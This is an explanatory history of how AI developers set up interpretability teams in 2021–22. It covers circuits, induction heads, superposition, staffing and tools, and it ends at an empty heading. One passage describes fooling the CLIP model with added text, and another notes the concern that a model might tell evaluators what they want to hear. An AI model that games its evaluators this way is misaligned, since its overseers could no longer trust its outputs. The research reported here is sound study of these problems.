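# How AI Labs and Startups Set Up Dedicated Interpretability Teams, 2021 to 2022

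## What interpretability research was, and who did it before 2021

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network behaves as it does by examining its internal workings or the influence of its inputs. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can go back and read it. To make a neural network, engineers choose a design and a training objective, and an automatic procedure then adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network does its task well. Because the procedure sets these numbers, the people who trained the network can't say how it does its task, even though it may sort photographs or translate text better than any program a person could write by hand.

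At first, only a fairly small set of researchers worked on interpretability. In 2021 and 2022 the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, along with two smaller organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture, each gave the work its own staff, money and agenda. Research groups at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning laboratory, pursued it for reasons of their own. These organisations worked from different assumptions about what an interpretability team is for, and those assumptions are hard to compare without some idea of what the researchers were studying.

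### Inside an image model

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers described in 2014. Given a photograph, it picks a category, such as a breed of dog. It is small by later standards, with around 10,000 neurons according to Distill, the online journal that published the most detailed series of studies of it. A group could examine that many neurons one by one.

A neuron in this sense is a short calculation. It takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before, multiplies each by a number (a weight), adds everything up together with a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative:

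activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

The a's are the outputs of the earlier neurons, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Training sets the weights and the constant, which then stay fixed. The neuron's output, called its activation, changes with every image. For example, if one earlier neuron has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, another has an activation of 1 and a weight of −1, and the constant is zero, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, and the neuron's activation is 1.

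Ten neurons in one of InceptionV1's early layers respond to curves. Each fires most strongly for curves in one orientation and less as the curve rotates, until another of the ten fires more strongly. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, who described these neurons in *Curve Detectors* (2020), expected to understand them in a week but spent months on them. The neurons came to detect curves as a by-product of training the network to classify images.

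A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve in a given orientation. Often a single neuron represents a single feature, but some neurons respond to several. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The paper therefore defines a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in a layer, with a single neuron as the simplest case. It also describes a layer in InceptionV1 that contains a clean car detector, followed by a layer that spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The paper explains this as superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, but it makes the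 network much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a researcher has to untangle 25 possible connections behind a single weight.

A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The curve detectors take most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position in the image. Olah and colleagues found that when the two detectors share an orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve of the same shape. The later neuron therefore receives a high total input when each point along an arc contains a short stretch of curve oriented to match the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights, which lower the total.

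Language models use a different design, the transformer. A transformer treats text as a sequence of positions, each roughly a word, and its layers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the example of the induction head, which finds a previous occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared in a text, an induction head makes "Lovelace" a likely continuation the next time "Ada" appears. InceptionV1 has no attention heads, and Olah also reported much more superposition in transformers than in image models, so researchers who moved from images to language had a lot to work out anew.

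### Attribution, concept testing and reverse-engineering

People who say they work on interpretability may want quite different things, and the curve detectors can illustrate three of them.

Attribution is the attempt to work out which inputs mattered to an output. A bank might use it to find which line of an application lowered a credit score, or a radiologist to find which patch of a scan led to a diagnosis. For a single neuron, the contribution of each earlier neuron is simply its activation times its weight (+2 and −1 in the invented example above). Across many layers the calculation is no longer a simple sum, and researchers have proposed rival methods. Cammarata and colleagues used the single-layer version to check a neuron that may have been a clock detector, since many of the photographs that excited it most were of clocks. They traced its response to the curves in those photographs.

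Concept testing starts with a human idea and checks whether the network represents it. The researcher collects examples that have the property and examples that lack it, then checks whether the activations distinguish the two groups, often by training a small classifier on them. Nick Cammarata did a manual version for the same neuron. He sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve, without seeing how the neuron had responded, and then compared his labels with its activations. The groups separated cleanly at strong activations but less cleanly at weak ones. When the team weighted each activation level by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent. The team put the rest down to labelling mistakes and noisy images. That is plausible, since attribution revealed faint curves that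 Cammarata had missed, but the 55 per cent figure alone would not convince a sceptic. Even with careful labelling, concept testing does not show whether the rest of the network uses a property found in the activations.

Reverse-engineering aims to recover the algorithm a network has learned. Researchers now call this branch mechanistic interpretability, and Olah compares it to recovering source code from a compiled program, with features as the variables and weights as the instructions. It allows a much stricter test of whether an explanation is right. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote their own weights by hand, following their account of how the curve detectors work, and found that the artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of curve sizes and orientations. Olah (2020) had described the copy in a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits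 in CNNs*, as hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a short Python program filling in the weights. He also reported that when the team removed a detector for animal heads and necks facing right, the model began to misclassify animals that faced right. A researcher whose explanation was appealing but wrong would be unlikely to get either result.

This rigour makes the work hard to scale. By the time of that talk, the team estimated that they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons "quite well". In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, chiefly weights). The largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions.

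According to Olah, interpretability research in 2020 generally did not aim to reverse-engineer neural networks. The field also had no agreed way of judging results. Olah and colleagues wrote that researchers from a deep-learning background tended to want a benchmark, while those who studied how people use computers preferred to test explanations on users. They proposed studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making small claims that an experiment could refute. Many researchers doubted that networks could be understood this way. One body of work suggested that image models respond mainly to texture and that neurons that appear meaningful are misleading.

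### From Google Brain to Clarity

Chris Olah, who co-authored most of this work, spent four years at Google Brain building tools to show what happens inside neural networks. He was second author of the 2015 article that launched DeepDream, a program that added eyes and dogs to photographs. Feature visualisation, a related but more useful technique, starts from random noise and alters the image step by step until a chosen neuron fires as strongly as possible. Everything in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire, which rules out some of the coincidences that mislead people who only look at photographs that activate the neuron.

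Olah told 80,000 Hours that he had tried to describe networks through topology, which did not scale past trivial cases, and then by compressing their activations into fewer dimensions, which did not work well either. He settled on an "almost stupidly simple approach" of finding out what each neuron does and how the neurons connect. He said he was curious how these systems did things that no programmer knew how to do. He was also worried about safety, because testing covers only the situations that somebody thought to test, and a system might give the right answers for the wrong reasons.

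According to the contribution statement in *Zoom In*, Olah first tried to explain neurons through their weights in 2018. Gabriel Goh extended the work and found the first recurring pattern, in which negative weights make a neuron more specialised. Cammarata then took up larger and deeper circuits, and Ludwig Schubert analysed a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, which is probably a cue for the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. When *Zoom In* appeared in March 2020, all its authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation, and Olah credited the thinking of "the entire Clarity team", which was OpenAI's interpretability team.

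*Zoom In* opened the Circuits series, which ran to nine articles in Distill, which Olah co-founded. The Transformer Circuits Thread, the series' successor at Anthropic, dates it from March 2020 to April 2021. *Zoom In* made three claims that it acknowledged were speculative: that features are the basic units of networks, that weights join them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. It offered only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, such as curve detectors turning up in four separate image models. That claim mattered to anyone considering funding such work, because researchers would have to start again with each new model if its features and circuits were unrelated to those in earlier ones. The later articles were mostly narrow studies, including a catalogue of the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers, the two studies of curves and a set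 of methods for displaying weights.

The series was also an open collaboration. Its public discussion channel had more than 300 members in 2020, though Olah counted only about 20 as active, and about ten researchers at several institutions had circuits projects under way. Because the contributors included people outside the OpenAI team, the team's size has to be inferred. The best evidence is the final slide of Olah's 2020 talk, which separates the Clarity team from "friends at other orgs". The rest of the evidence comes from the author lists that ML Anthology compiles and the contribution statements in the articles.

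| Person | In *Zoom In*, March 2020 | In Olah's 2020 slides | Contribution on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | Author | Speaker | First work on weights; research advice |
| Nick Cammarata | Author | Clarity team | Curve detectors; larger circuits |
| Gabriel Goh | Author | Clarity team | First recurring pattern; curve-tracing code |
| Ludwig Schubert | Author | Clarity team | Frequency detectors; computing infrastructure |
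| Michael Petrov | Author | Clarity team | Research tools |
| Shan Carter | Author | Another organisation | Research tools; figure design |
| Chelsea Voss | Receives thanks | Absent | Co-author from 2020; lead author of two articles in 2021 |

Five people, including Olah, were certainly on the team in mid-2020. Voss was probably a sixth by the end of the year, since she co-wrote six of the eight later articles, though authorship doesn't prove membership. Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim appear on only one article. Clarity therefore had five or six members until December 2020, when Olah left OpenAI with several colleagues to help found Anthropic.

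### Standing teams, and the bets on them

A standing team is meant to outlast any single paper, unlike a few people at a company who write one together. An outsider can check whether a group has a named lead, its own job openings, a stated agenda, and continuity from one paper to the next. Job openings can be especially telling, because they show that the company is committing money to new staff. Anthropic, for example, has advertised for researchers and engineers to join its interpretability team, and the posting specifies mechanistic interpretability.

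Clarity shows three of the signs. Olah led it, and its work continued through nine articles. Its agenda was public and very ambitious. In a 2020 talk, Olah set the challenge of fully understanding one neural network, which he said no one had yet done for any non-trivial case. The evidence of hiring is weak, since *Zoom In* and the Circuits page invited readers to join a discussion channel and take on small projects rather than offering salaried posts at OpenAI. Continuity between papers is also a fairly easy condition to meet when the team's lead has been there since the first experiment. At the start of 2021, OpenAI faced the harder question of whether the work could continue after his departure.

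The case for such teams was not obvious at that point. Olah has recalled a colleague of many years telling him matter-of-factly that all interpretability research was "bullshit". In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he called the idea that people can understand neural networks, given enough effort, a big bet that most others weren't making.

The organisations that made some version of that bet gave interpretability different roles. Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time), made it a founding function. At OpenAI and DeepMind it became one strand of a wider programme in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and it had to compete with other alignment approaches for staff. Redwood Research, a non-profit, and Conjecture, a venture-backed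 startup, pursued it as independent organisations set up to work on safety. Google Brain's groups had no safety mandate, so they had to justify their interpretability work as science or as something useful to the people who build and use models.

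## Anthropic: interpretability as a founding function

Anthropic's founders made interpretability part of the company's agenda when they started it in early 2021. They planned to train large language models, study their internals and improve them with human feedback. Olah told 80,000 Hours that a "big bet on interpretability" was unusual for an AI company. It was also expensive, because it came with a computing cluster that cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Researchers can spend far less by studying networks that other people have trained, so the founders needed a reason to train and study models in one company.

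### Why train the models too

Olah thought that, unless something dramatic happened, other companies would go on building larger models whatever safety researchers did. He also thought that large models differ in kind from small ones. Some of the largest language models of the time gave wrong answers to questions even though they demonstrably had the information to answer correctly. Nobody could have studied this fault in a small model, which can barely produce a coherent answer. If he was right on both counts, safety researchers needed large models to work on, and they could wait for someone else's or train their own.

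Olah estimated that waiting would put them one to three years behind, and he called safety research that plays catch-up "a losing game". An academic group with a couple of GPUs, the chips that run neural networks, would be closer to three years behind. A safety group inside a company that trained large models would still be about a year behind, or perhaps six months, if it didn't work closely with the people training them. Large models break much of the software researchers normally use, they cost a lot to run, and often only the people who trained them know how to handle them.

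These figures are stronger evidence against doing this work at universities than against doing it at existing AI companies. Olah's example of research that needed a state-of-the-art model was a study he had done at OpenAI, which described neurons that respond to the same subject, such as Spider-Man, whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written name. So OpenAI had already given an interpretability team the access it needed. By Olah's numbers, Anthropic stood to gain six months to a year over a team like Clarity.

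The case also rested on what a company could learn by combining the two kinds of work. As developers make models larger, the average error falls along a smooth and predictable curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Particular abilities, such as arithmetic, don't follow this curve and can appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. Olah suspected that abrupt changes in circuits caused these jumps. To check this, a researcher needs a series of models of different sizes and a good knowledge of how they were trained.

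The founders expected this work to help them build better products as well as safer ones. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he wanted research advances that would let the company "build more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. Olah told 80,000 Hours that many organisations could now build models that could do something useful, but that nobody understood or trusted the models, which was starting to limit their commercial value.

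The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the concern that a safety company training large models would speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. Olah had a lot of sympathy with this. He agreed that each time developers are seen using more computing power, they reinforce that trend a little, and he worried about races in which companies cut corners. His main answer was that if safety research on large models achieves, say, 20 times as much as the same effort elsewhere, the benefit could far outweigh the harm. He added that anyone who wanted a moratorium on large models would need compelling evidence of danger, and he saw no way to get it without working on the models themselves.

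The figure of 20 was an illustration, not a measurement. Olah also suggested in the same interview that a few organisations might train models while many people studied them, which he thought would suit interpretability well. That weakens the argument that an interpretability team needs its own supercomputer. The argument is much stronger for questions that can be answered only by training a model in a particular way, and the team's papers show how often it asked such questions.

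### Who left OpenAI

Most of Anthropic's early staff left their previous jobs in December 2020, as Olah did, or in January 2021, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). The company registered in California on 3 February.

The eleven in the headline are Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research; his sister Daniela Amodei, formerly its vice-president of safety and policy; and nine other former employees the article names. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* reports around 12 people besides the Amodeis, or about 14 in total. Soon after the company announced its plans, Olah told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had 17 people altogether.

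These counts can be reconciled. AI Business counted "at least nine" former OpenAI employees among those publicly listed. Its list omits Olah, who certainly came from OpenAI, so the true figure was at least 12. Danny Hernandez, who had written for OpenAI's blog and whom Olah called a colleague in the interview, is probably a thirteenth. Tech Brew's approximate total of 14 is therefore plausible, and it would leave about three people who came from elsewhere, including Andy Jones, the founder of Cartograph.ai. The headline may still exaggerate the break, since AI Business doesn't give the most recent job of each of the nine.

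Very few of these people had worked on interpretability. Jack Clark had been OpenAI's policy director, and Tom Brown had been the lead engineer on GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Sam McCandlish had been a research lead, Amanda Askell a research scientist and Catherine Olsson a software engineer. AI Business describes the other four (Tom Henighan, Kamal Ndousse, Benjamin Mann and Nicholas Joseph) only as technical staff. Olah is the only one known to have belonged to Clarity.

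His closest colleagues from that team did not follow him, at least at first. Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Chelsea Voss are not listed as authors on any of Anthropic's four main interpretability papers of 2021 and 2022. The first paper's acknowledgements list Cammarata, Goh and Voss among people thanked for comments and conversations. Shan Carter, who had contributed to the Circuits articles from another organisation, is listed as an Anthropic author on *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023). Anthropic therefore started with Clarity's leader and methods, but had to find or train nearly all its other interpretability researchers.

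### What the company promised investors

Anthropic announced its first big investment round, a $124 million Series A, on 28 May 2021. It said it would use the money to develop large-scale systems that were "steerable, interpretable, and robust". It listed tools and techniques for making large models more interpretable as an area of focus, along with reliability and human feedback. It cited the team's earlier research on circuits and multimodal neurons (the study that included the Spider-Man neuron) as evidence of experience. Of the people credited on that research, only Olah appears on the four papers, so Anthropic's claim to experience in interpretability depended heavily on him.

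Anthropic did not commit to a particular result. Tech Brew noted that it had few details of how the company would carry out its plans, and reported that Daniela Amodei hoped to have more to share later in the year. The first interpretability paper came out on 22 December, just within that period.

Anthropic's investors could tolerate this vagueness. The round was led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who Olah said "cares a lot about AI safety". Olah said that the funders who joined him were individuals rather than venture capital firms. Anthropic was also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a mission that it may put ahead of shareholder value. AI Business pointed out that such a company reports on its own progress to stockholders every other year, with no outside audit. The structure allowed the founders to concentrate on research but did not require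 them to.

When Anthropic announced a $580 million Series B in April 2022, it claimed progress in "mathematically reverse engineering the behavior of small language models" and said it had begun to understand the source of pattern-matching in large ones. These claims closely match the two papers it had published by then, and the wording is fairly careful, since the evidence was much weaker for large models than for small ones. The company also gave interpretability a more specific purpose. It wanted to build models with better safeguards from the start, and it needed tools to look inside them and confirm that the safeguards worked.

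Sam Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led this round. Anthropic had grown to about 40 people. Interpretability was part of the founders' pitch to investors, but Anthropic did not say in either announcement how much of the money would go to it. The second announcement also covers human feedback, sudden changes in model performance and the effects of AI on society.

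### From images to language

The team published its papers on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. In the first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues tried to do for language models what the Circuits series had done for an image model. They began with very small transformers, which had at most two layers of attention heads and no layers of neurons. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers of attention heads, alternating with layers of neurons.

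Each position in the text has a running list of numbers, which they call the residual stream. Every attention head reads from it and adds its own output back in. Because the outputs simply add up, the model's calculation can be rewritten as a sum over separate routes from the words that go in to the prediction that comes out. For a model with one layer of heads, the score it gives each possible next word is

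score = direct route + route through head 1 + route through head 2 + …

The direct route uses only the current word, so it can learn little more than which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A route through a head can also use an earlier word. If "keep" appeared a few words ago and the current word is "in", it can raise the score of "mind". In each head, one set of weights determines which earlier word the head uses, and another determines how that word affects the prediction, so a researcher can study the two sets separately.

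In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first, which makes the induction head possible. In the "Ada Lovelace" example, a head in the first layer copies information about each word into the position after it, so the position of "Lovelace" contains a record that "Ada" came before. When the model reaches the second "Ada", a head in the second layer uses that record to find "Lovelace" and raises its score. A one-layer model can't do this because it has no earlier layer to write the record.

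Elhage and colleagues left layers of neurons out of the models they studied because they had found neurons in language models much harder to form hypotheses about than attention heads. They gave a nearly complete account of the resulting attention-only models, but those models were not useful in practice. They called their lack of progress on layers of neurons a major weakness of the work.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues moved on to realistic models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), asking whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to predict later parts of a text better than earlier ones. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured this ability by comparing each model's error at the 50th token (a word or part of a word) with its error at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, most of the ability appeared abruptly, between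 roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads formed during the same period.

To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, the team altered the design of some models so that the abrupt change happened at a different point in training, and found that induction heads and in-context learning shifted together. They also removed attention heads from the small models one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all, and measured how much worse the predictions became. They judged the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning to be strong and causal in small models without layers of neurons, but only medium and correlational in large ones.

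Olah had wanted a model-training company to ask this sort of question. Olsson and colleagues believed they had given the first mechanistic account of an abrupt change during training, which they could do because they had saved snapshots of their own models as they trained. Removing heads was the most convincing test in the study, but it also took the most computing power, so they did it only in the small models. Outside researchers could check some of the work without Anthropic's resources. Redwood Research replicated the basic finding in two-layer models, and Tom Lieberum, a master's student in Amsterdam, found what looked like induction heads in published models.

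### From neurons to superposition

The layers of neurons remained. In June 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried changing the model so that its neurons would be easier to read. The team suspected that superposition was making many of them unreadable. They replaced the function that turns a neuron's total input into its activation with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

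SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the layer, and softmax turns it into shares that add up to one, with most of the total going to the largest inputs. If four neurons receive 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first outputs about 3.8. If they receive 1, 1, 1 and 1, each outputs only 0.25. A feature that has a neuron to itself is barely reduced, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks, so training should favour giving features their own neurons.

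In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35 per cent to 60 per cent, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. On its own, the new activation function made a model perform like one 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a step that rescales the activations removed this loss in performance, but Elhage and colleagues came to believe it did so partly by letting features spread across many neurons back in as smaller activations. The change may therefore have made some features harder to see, even though it made others easier to see. They still thought it worthwhile and took the results as moderate evidence for superposition.

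Of the four papers, this one best supports the founders' case. A team that receives finished models can study them but can't change their design. Elhage and colleagues compared themselves to reverse engineers who also get to design the hardware. To measure any loss in performance from their change, they had to train models with and without it at several sizes. Someone working only with small models would also have missed that the benefit fell at the largest size.

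The fourth paper hardly needed the cluster at all. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built tiny networks and trained them on artificial data, so that they knew exactly which features the data contained. The network has to squeeze a list of features, x, into a shorter list, h, and then recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants, and x′ is the network's reconstruction of x. Some features affect the network's score more than others. The team gave a network five features and room for two numbers. When most features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was usually absent, it stored more than two by letting them overlap.

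The simplest overlap stores two features in one number, with opposite signs. Suppose h = x₁ − x₂, and the network recovers x₁ as max(0, h) and x₂ as max(0, −h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, h is 0.8 and the network recovers 0.8 and 0, which is right. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, h is 0.3 and the network recovers 0.3 and 0, which is wrong for both. The arrangement is useful only if the two features rarely occur together. It also depends on the max function, and a version of the network without it never stored more features than it had dimensions.

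Elhage and colleagues believed they were the first to unambiguously demonstrate superposition in a neural network. They warned that it was very unclear how far the results would carry over to real networks. Even so, the paper changed what the team had to do next. In the Circuits series and for most of the team's first two years, researchers had hoped to find readable neurons or, as in June, to train models that had more of them. If networks benefit from overlapping their features, unreadable neurons are to be expected, and researchers need a way to separate the features after training.

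### Researchers, engineers and tools

The author lists make the interpretability team look larger than it was. *A Mathematical Framework* has 25 authors, at least 11 of whom had worked at OpenAI, but they include much of the company, even its policy director. The contribution statements and the marks beside the names show more accurately who did the research. In December 2021, *A Mathematical Framework* listed only three core researchers (Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Olsson), with Olah leading the project. By September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* had five core contributors, one of them from Harvard.

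| Person | Known background | Papers, out of four | Contribution on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | Led Clarity at OpenAI | 4 | Discovered induction heads; basic theory; visualisation tools |
| Catherine Olsson | Former OpenAI software engineer | 4 | Did most of the research on in-context learning |
| Nelson Elhage | Not on the press list of OpenAI staff | 4 | Built the main research tool; trained the small models; first author of three papers |
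| Neel Nanda | Not on the press list | 3 | Theory of how attention heads combine; left by June 2022 |
| Tristan Hume | Not on the press list | 2 | Second author of both papers on superposition |
| Nicholas Schiefer | Not on the press list | 1 | Core contributor to the toy models |
| Martin Wattenberg | Harvard | 1 | Core contributor to the toy models |

Olsson is therefore the only core researcher besides Olah with a known OpenAI background, and her title there was in engineering. Most of the other former OpenAI staff helped provide the models to study. Brown, McCandlish and Jared Kaplan led model training, to which most of the technical staff contributed. Henighan and Nova DasSarma managed the computing cluster, and DasSarma helped the interpretability researchers run unusual jobs on it.

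The division between research and engineering was loose. The first paper lists Elhage as a core contributor to both. He found evidence that some neurons clear old information out of the residual stream, and he wrote the software that let his colleagues look for such behavior. Olah told 80,000 Hours that people constantly programmed in pairs and set the research agenda as a group. The company advertised for researchers and engineers separately, but it wanted "ML generalists" who would do whatever moved the research forward.

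The three people Olah most wanted to hire in 2021 were an engineer to keep the cluster running, another to make large models run efficiently on it, and a security specialist. Researchers were looking after the cluster themselves at the time, and by his account not especially well. He thought either engineer could plausibly improve its reliability or efficiency by 10 per cent, which would be worth millions of dollars a year. For interpretability, the company advertised for a data visualisation specialist. Olah compared the role to glassmaking in early chemistry, which allowed chemists to do experiments that had been impossible before.

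*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), published on the same day as the team's first paper, describes the team's most important software tool. A researcher who studies a small network usually loads it into an interactive notebook, runs some text through it and reads off the activations. The largest models don't fit on one GPU, or even on one computer with several GPUs, and the notebook has no obvious way to reach activations scattered across machines.

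Garcon runs the model on a server and gives the researcher a list of named points inside it. The researcher attaches a short piece of code, called a probe, to any of these points and sends text through the model. The probe can copy the activations at that point or change them, for instance by setting one neuron to zero to see how the prediction changes. Garcon handles the communication between machines. Because the probe runs on the server, it can also keep a running record across passages. To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher can send millions of passages through the model and keep only the ten that activate it most. Sending back every activation for every passage would be orders of magnitude slower.

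The program is only about 1,000 lines long, but it relies heavily on software that Anthropic had already written for training models. By the end of 2021, Elhage and colleagues used it for essentially all their interpretability work, even on models small enough to run in a notebook, because a server could keep popular models loaded. Other teams at the company also used it. Elhage and Olsson built an internal website on top of it, where colleagues could look up passages that activated a given neuron or edit a text and watch the activations change. Olah wrote PySvelte, a library for making interactive diagrams.

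An error in another of the team's homemade libraries, which handled large tables of weights, produced a faulty diagram in the first paper and led the researchers to understate how much the attention heads in one model depended on each other. They later published a correction.

Garcon is good evidence for Olah's claim that safety research on large models needs special engineering, and that the engineers should sit close to the people who train the models. Anthropic released PySvelte to the public but only described Garcon, whose code was too closely tied to the company's own systems to be much use elsewhere. After leaving to do independent research, Nanda wrote Transformer Lens, an open-source library. In its documentation, he recalls being "extremely frustrated" by the tools available outside Anthropic and credits Garcon as the inspiration for the library's main features. He also tells newcomers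 that many important problems need only a small model and a notebook.

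## OpenAI: rebuilding interpretability inside an alignment programme

Olah, who led interpretability at OpenAI, left in December 2020, but most of his team, Clarity, stayed. At least four members were still there in March 2021, and by early April they had published the work they had under way. The next known interpretability paper from any of them at OpenAI came out 25 months later. By then, interpretability was the responsibility of the company's alignment researchers, who were mainly interested in training models with human feedback.

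### Finishing Clarity's projects

The publications list on Chelsea Voss's personal site includes five Circuits articles dated between 27 January and 8 April 2021, among them *Curve Circuits*. It also includes a 4 March paper describing the Spider-Man neuron, which reached a much wider audience.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined CLIP, an image model that OpenAI had announced in January. According to Kahn (*Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you*, 2021), OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet to predict which of 32,768 pieces of text went with each image.

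The team used feature visualisation and also ran a large collection of images through the model to see which ones activated a given neuron most. Both techniques already worked on older image models. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the company's summary of the paper, reported that the researchers could readily interpret most of the neurons in the version they studied.

Many of these neurons, like the Spider-Man neuron, responded to a subject rather than a shape. Cammarata connected them to a 2005 study of the human brain, which found a neuron that responded both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her name.

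The team could not find a neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognise a photograph taken there and sometimes even the neighbourhood. They believed CLIP stored this information as a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated form. A catalogue of single neurons would therefore miss some of the information in CLIP, even though its neurons were unusually easy to interpret.

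The paper also showed that text in an image could make CLIP misclassify it. One neuron responded both to piggy banks and to the text "$$$", and the team could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to the picture. Handwritten labels on real objects often worked too. The contribution notes credit the idea for this attack to Alec Radford, who had developed CLIP and noticed that it was learning to read, and say that Voss then confirmed it worked. Radford advised Goh every week, so the team had the close contact with a model's developers that Olah considered so important.

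Other neurons revealed prejudices that CLIP had picked up from its training data, such as one that linked the Middle East with terrorism. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that a relatively small number of extra training examples might break such associations, though this was an expectation, not a result. The idea fits one of Clarity's aims from before the split, which *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes as learning to audit neural networks more rigorously and systematically. An auditor who found a dangerous flaw could tell the developers to discard the model and train another.

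### Who stayed

The March 2021 paper lists an affiliation for most of its authors. The author list and contribution notes in OpenAI's next major interpretability paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), show which of them contributed to that later work.

| Person | Affiliation, March 2021 | Part in the CLIP study | Later interpretability work at OpenAI |
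|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel Goh | OpenAI | Research lead | Co-author in 2023 |
| Nick Cammarata | OpenAI | Emotion neurons; labelled over 1,500 images | Had the idea for the 2023 paper |
| Chelsea Voss | OpenAI | Tested the text attacks | None on her list |
| Michael Petrov | OpenAI | Found the Spider-Man neuron with Goh | Not an author in 2023 |
| Ludwig Schubert | None given | Infrastructure | Not an author in 2023 |
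| Chris Olah | None given | Framing; mentored the team | At Anthropic |

A missing affiliation weakly suggests that Schubert had left OpenAI by March 2021. Voss stayed and moved to other projects. After April 2021, her listed work is DALL·E 2, an image generator, followed by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and related releases. Several former Clarity members were still at the company in the second half of 2022, though most no longer worked on interpretability.

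OpenAI therefore kept people who knew how to do interpretability research, but they published little of it for about two years. Olah had mentored every member of the team on the CLIP study, and when he left, OpenAI lost the researcher who had set the agenda.

### Alignment through human feedback

Jan Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021. He had spent the previous four years at DeepMind, working on ways to train AI systems from human judgements (Filan, 2023, *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*). In August 2022, he and his colleagues John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out the company's three-part plan in *Our approach to alignment research* (OpenAI, 2022).

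The first was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. OpenAI had used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model 100 times larger that lacked this training. The extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3 originally, and about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

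The second part was to train models to help people judge work they can't easily check alone, such as a large program or a summary of a long book. OpenAI had trained a model to write criticisms of its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50 per cent more flaws on average. The third part was to train models to do alignment research themselves, with people mostly checking the results. Leike, Schulman and Wu believed checking this research would be much easier than producing it.

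All three parts depend on someone being able to recognise good work from a model's outputs. The company acknowledged that a model might learn to tell its evaluators what they wanted to hear, and that an AI assistant could amplify its own biases when helping with evaluation. Interpretability could in principle provide a separate check, because a researcher who can read a model's internal workings doesn't have to rely only on its answers.

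Yet the word "interpretability" appears only once in the statement of more than 1,000 words, in the list of limitations. There, OpenAI acknowledges that its plan "underemphasizes" robustness and interpretability and that the company is "currently underinvested" in both. In the next sentence, it invites suitable readers to apply for research scientist positions. The admission is the best evidence that interpretability had low priority at OpenAI that summer. In December, Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) still began its summary of the plan with perfecting human feedback.

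### Was there a team in 2021 and 2022?

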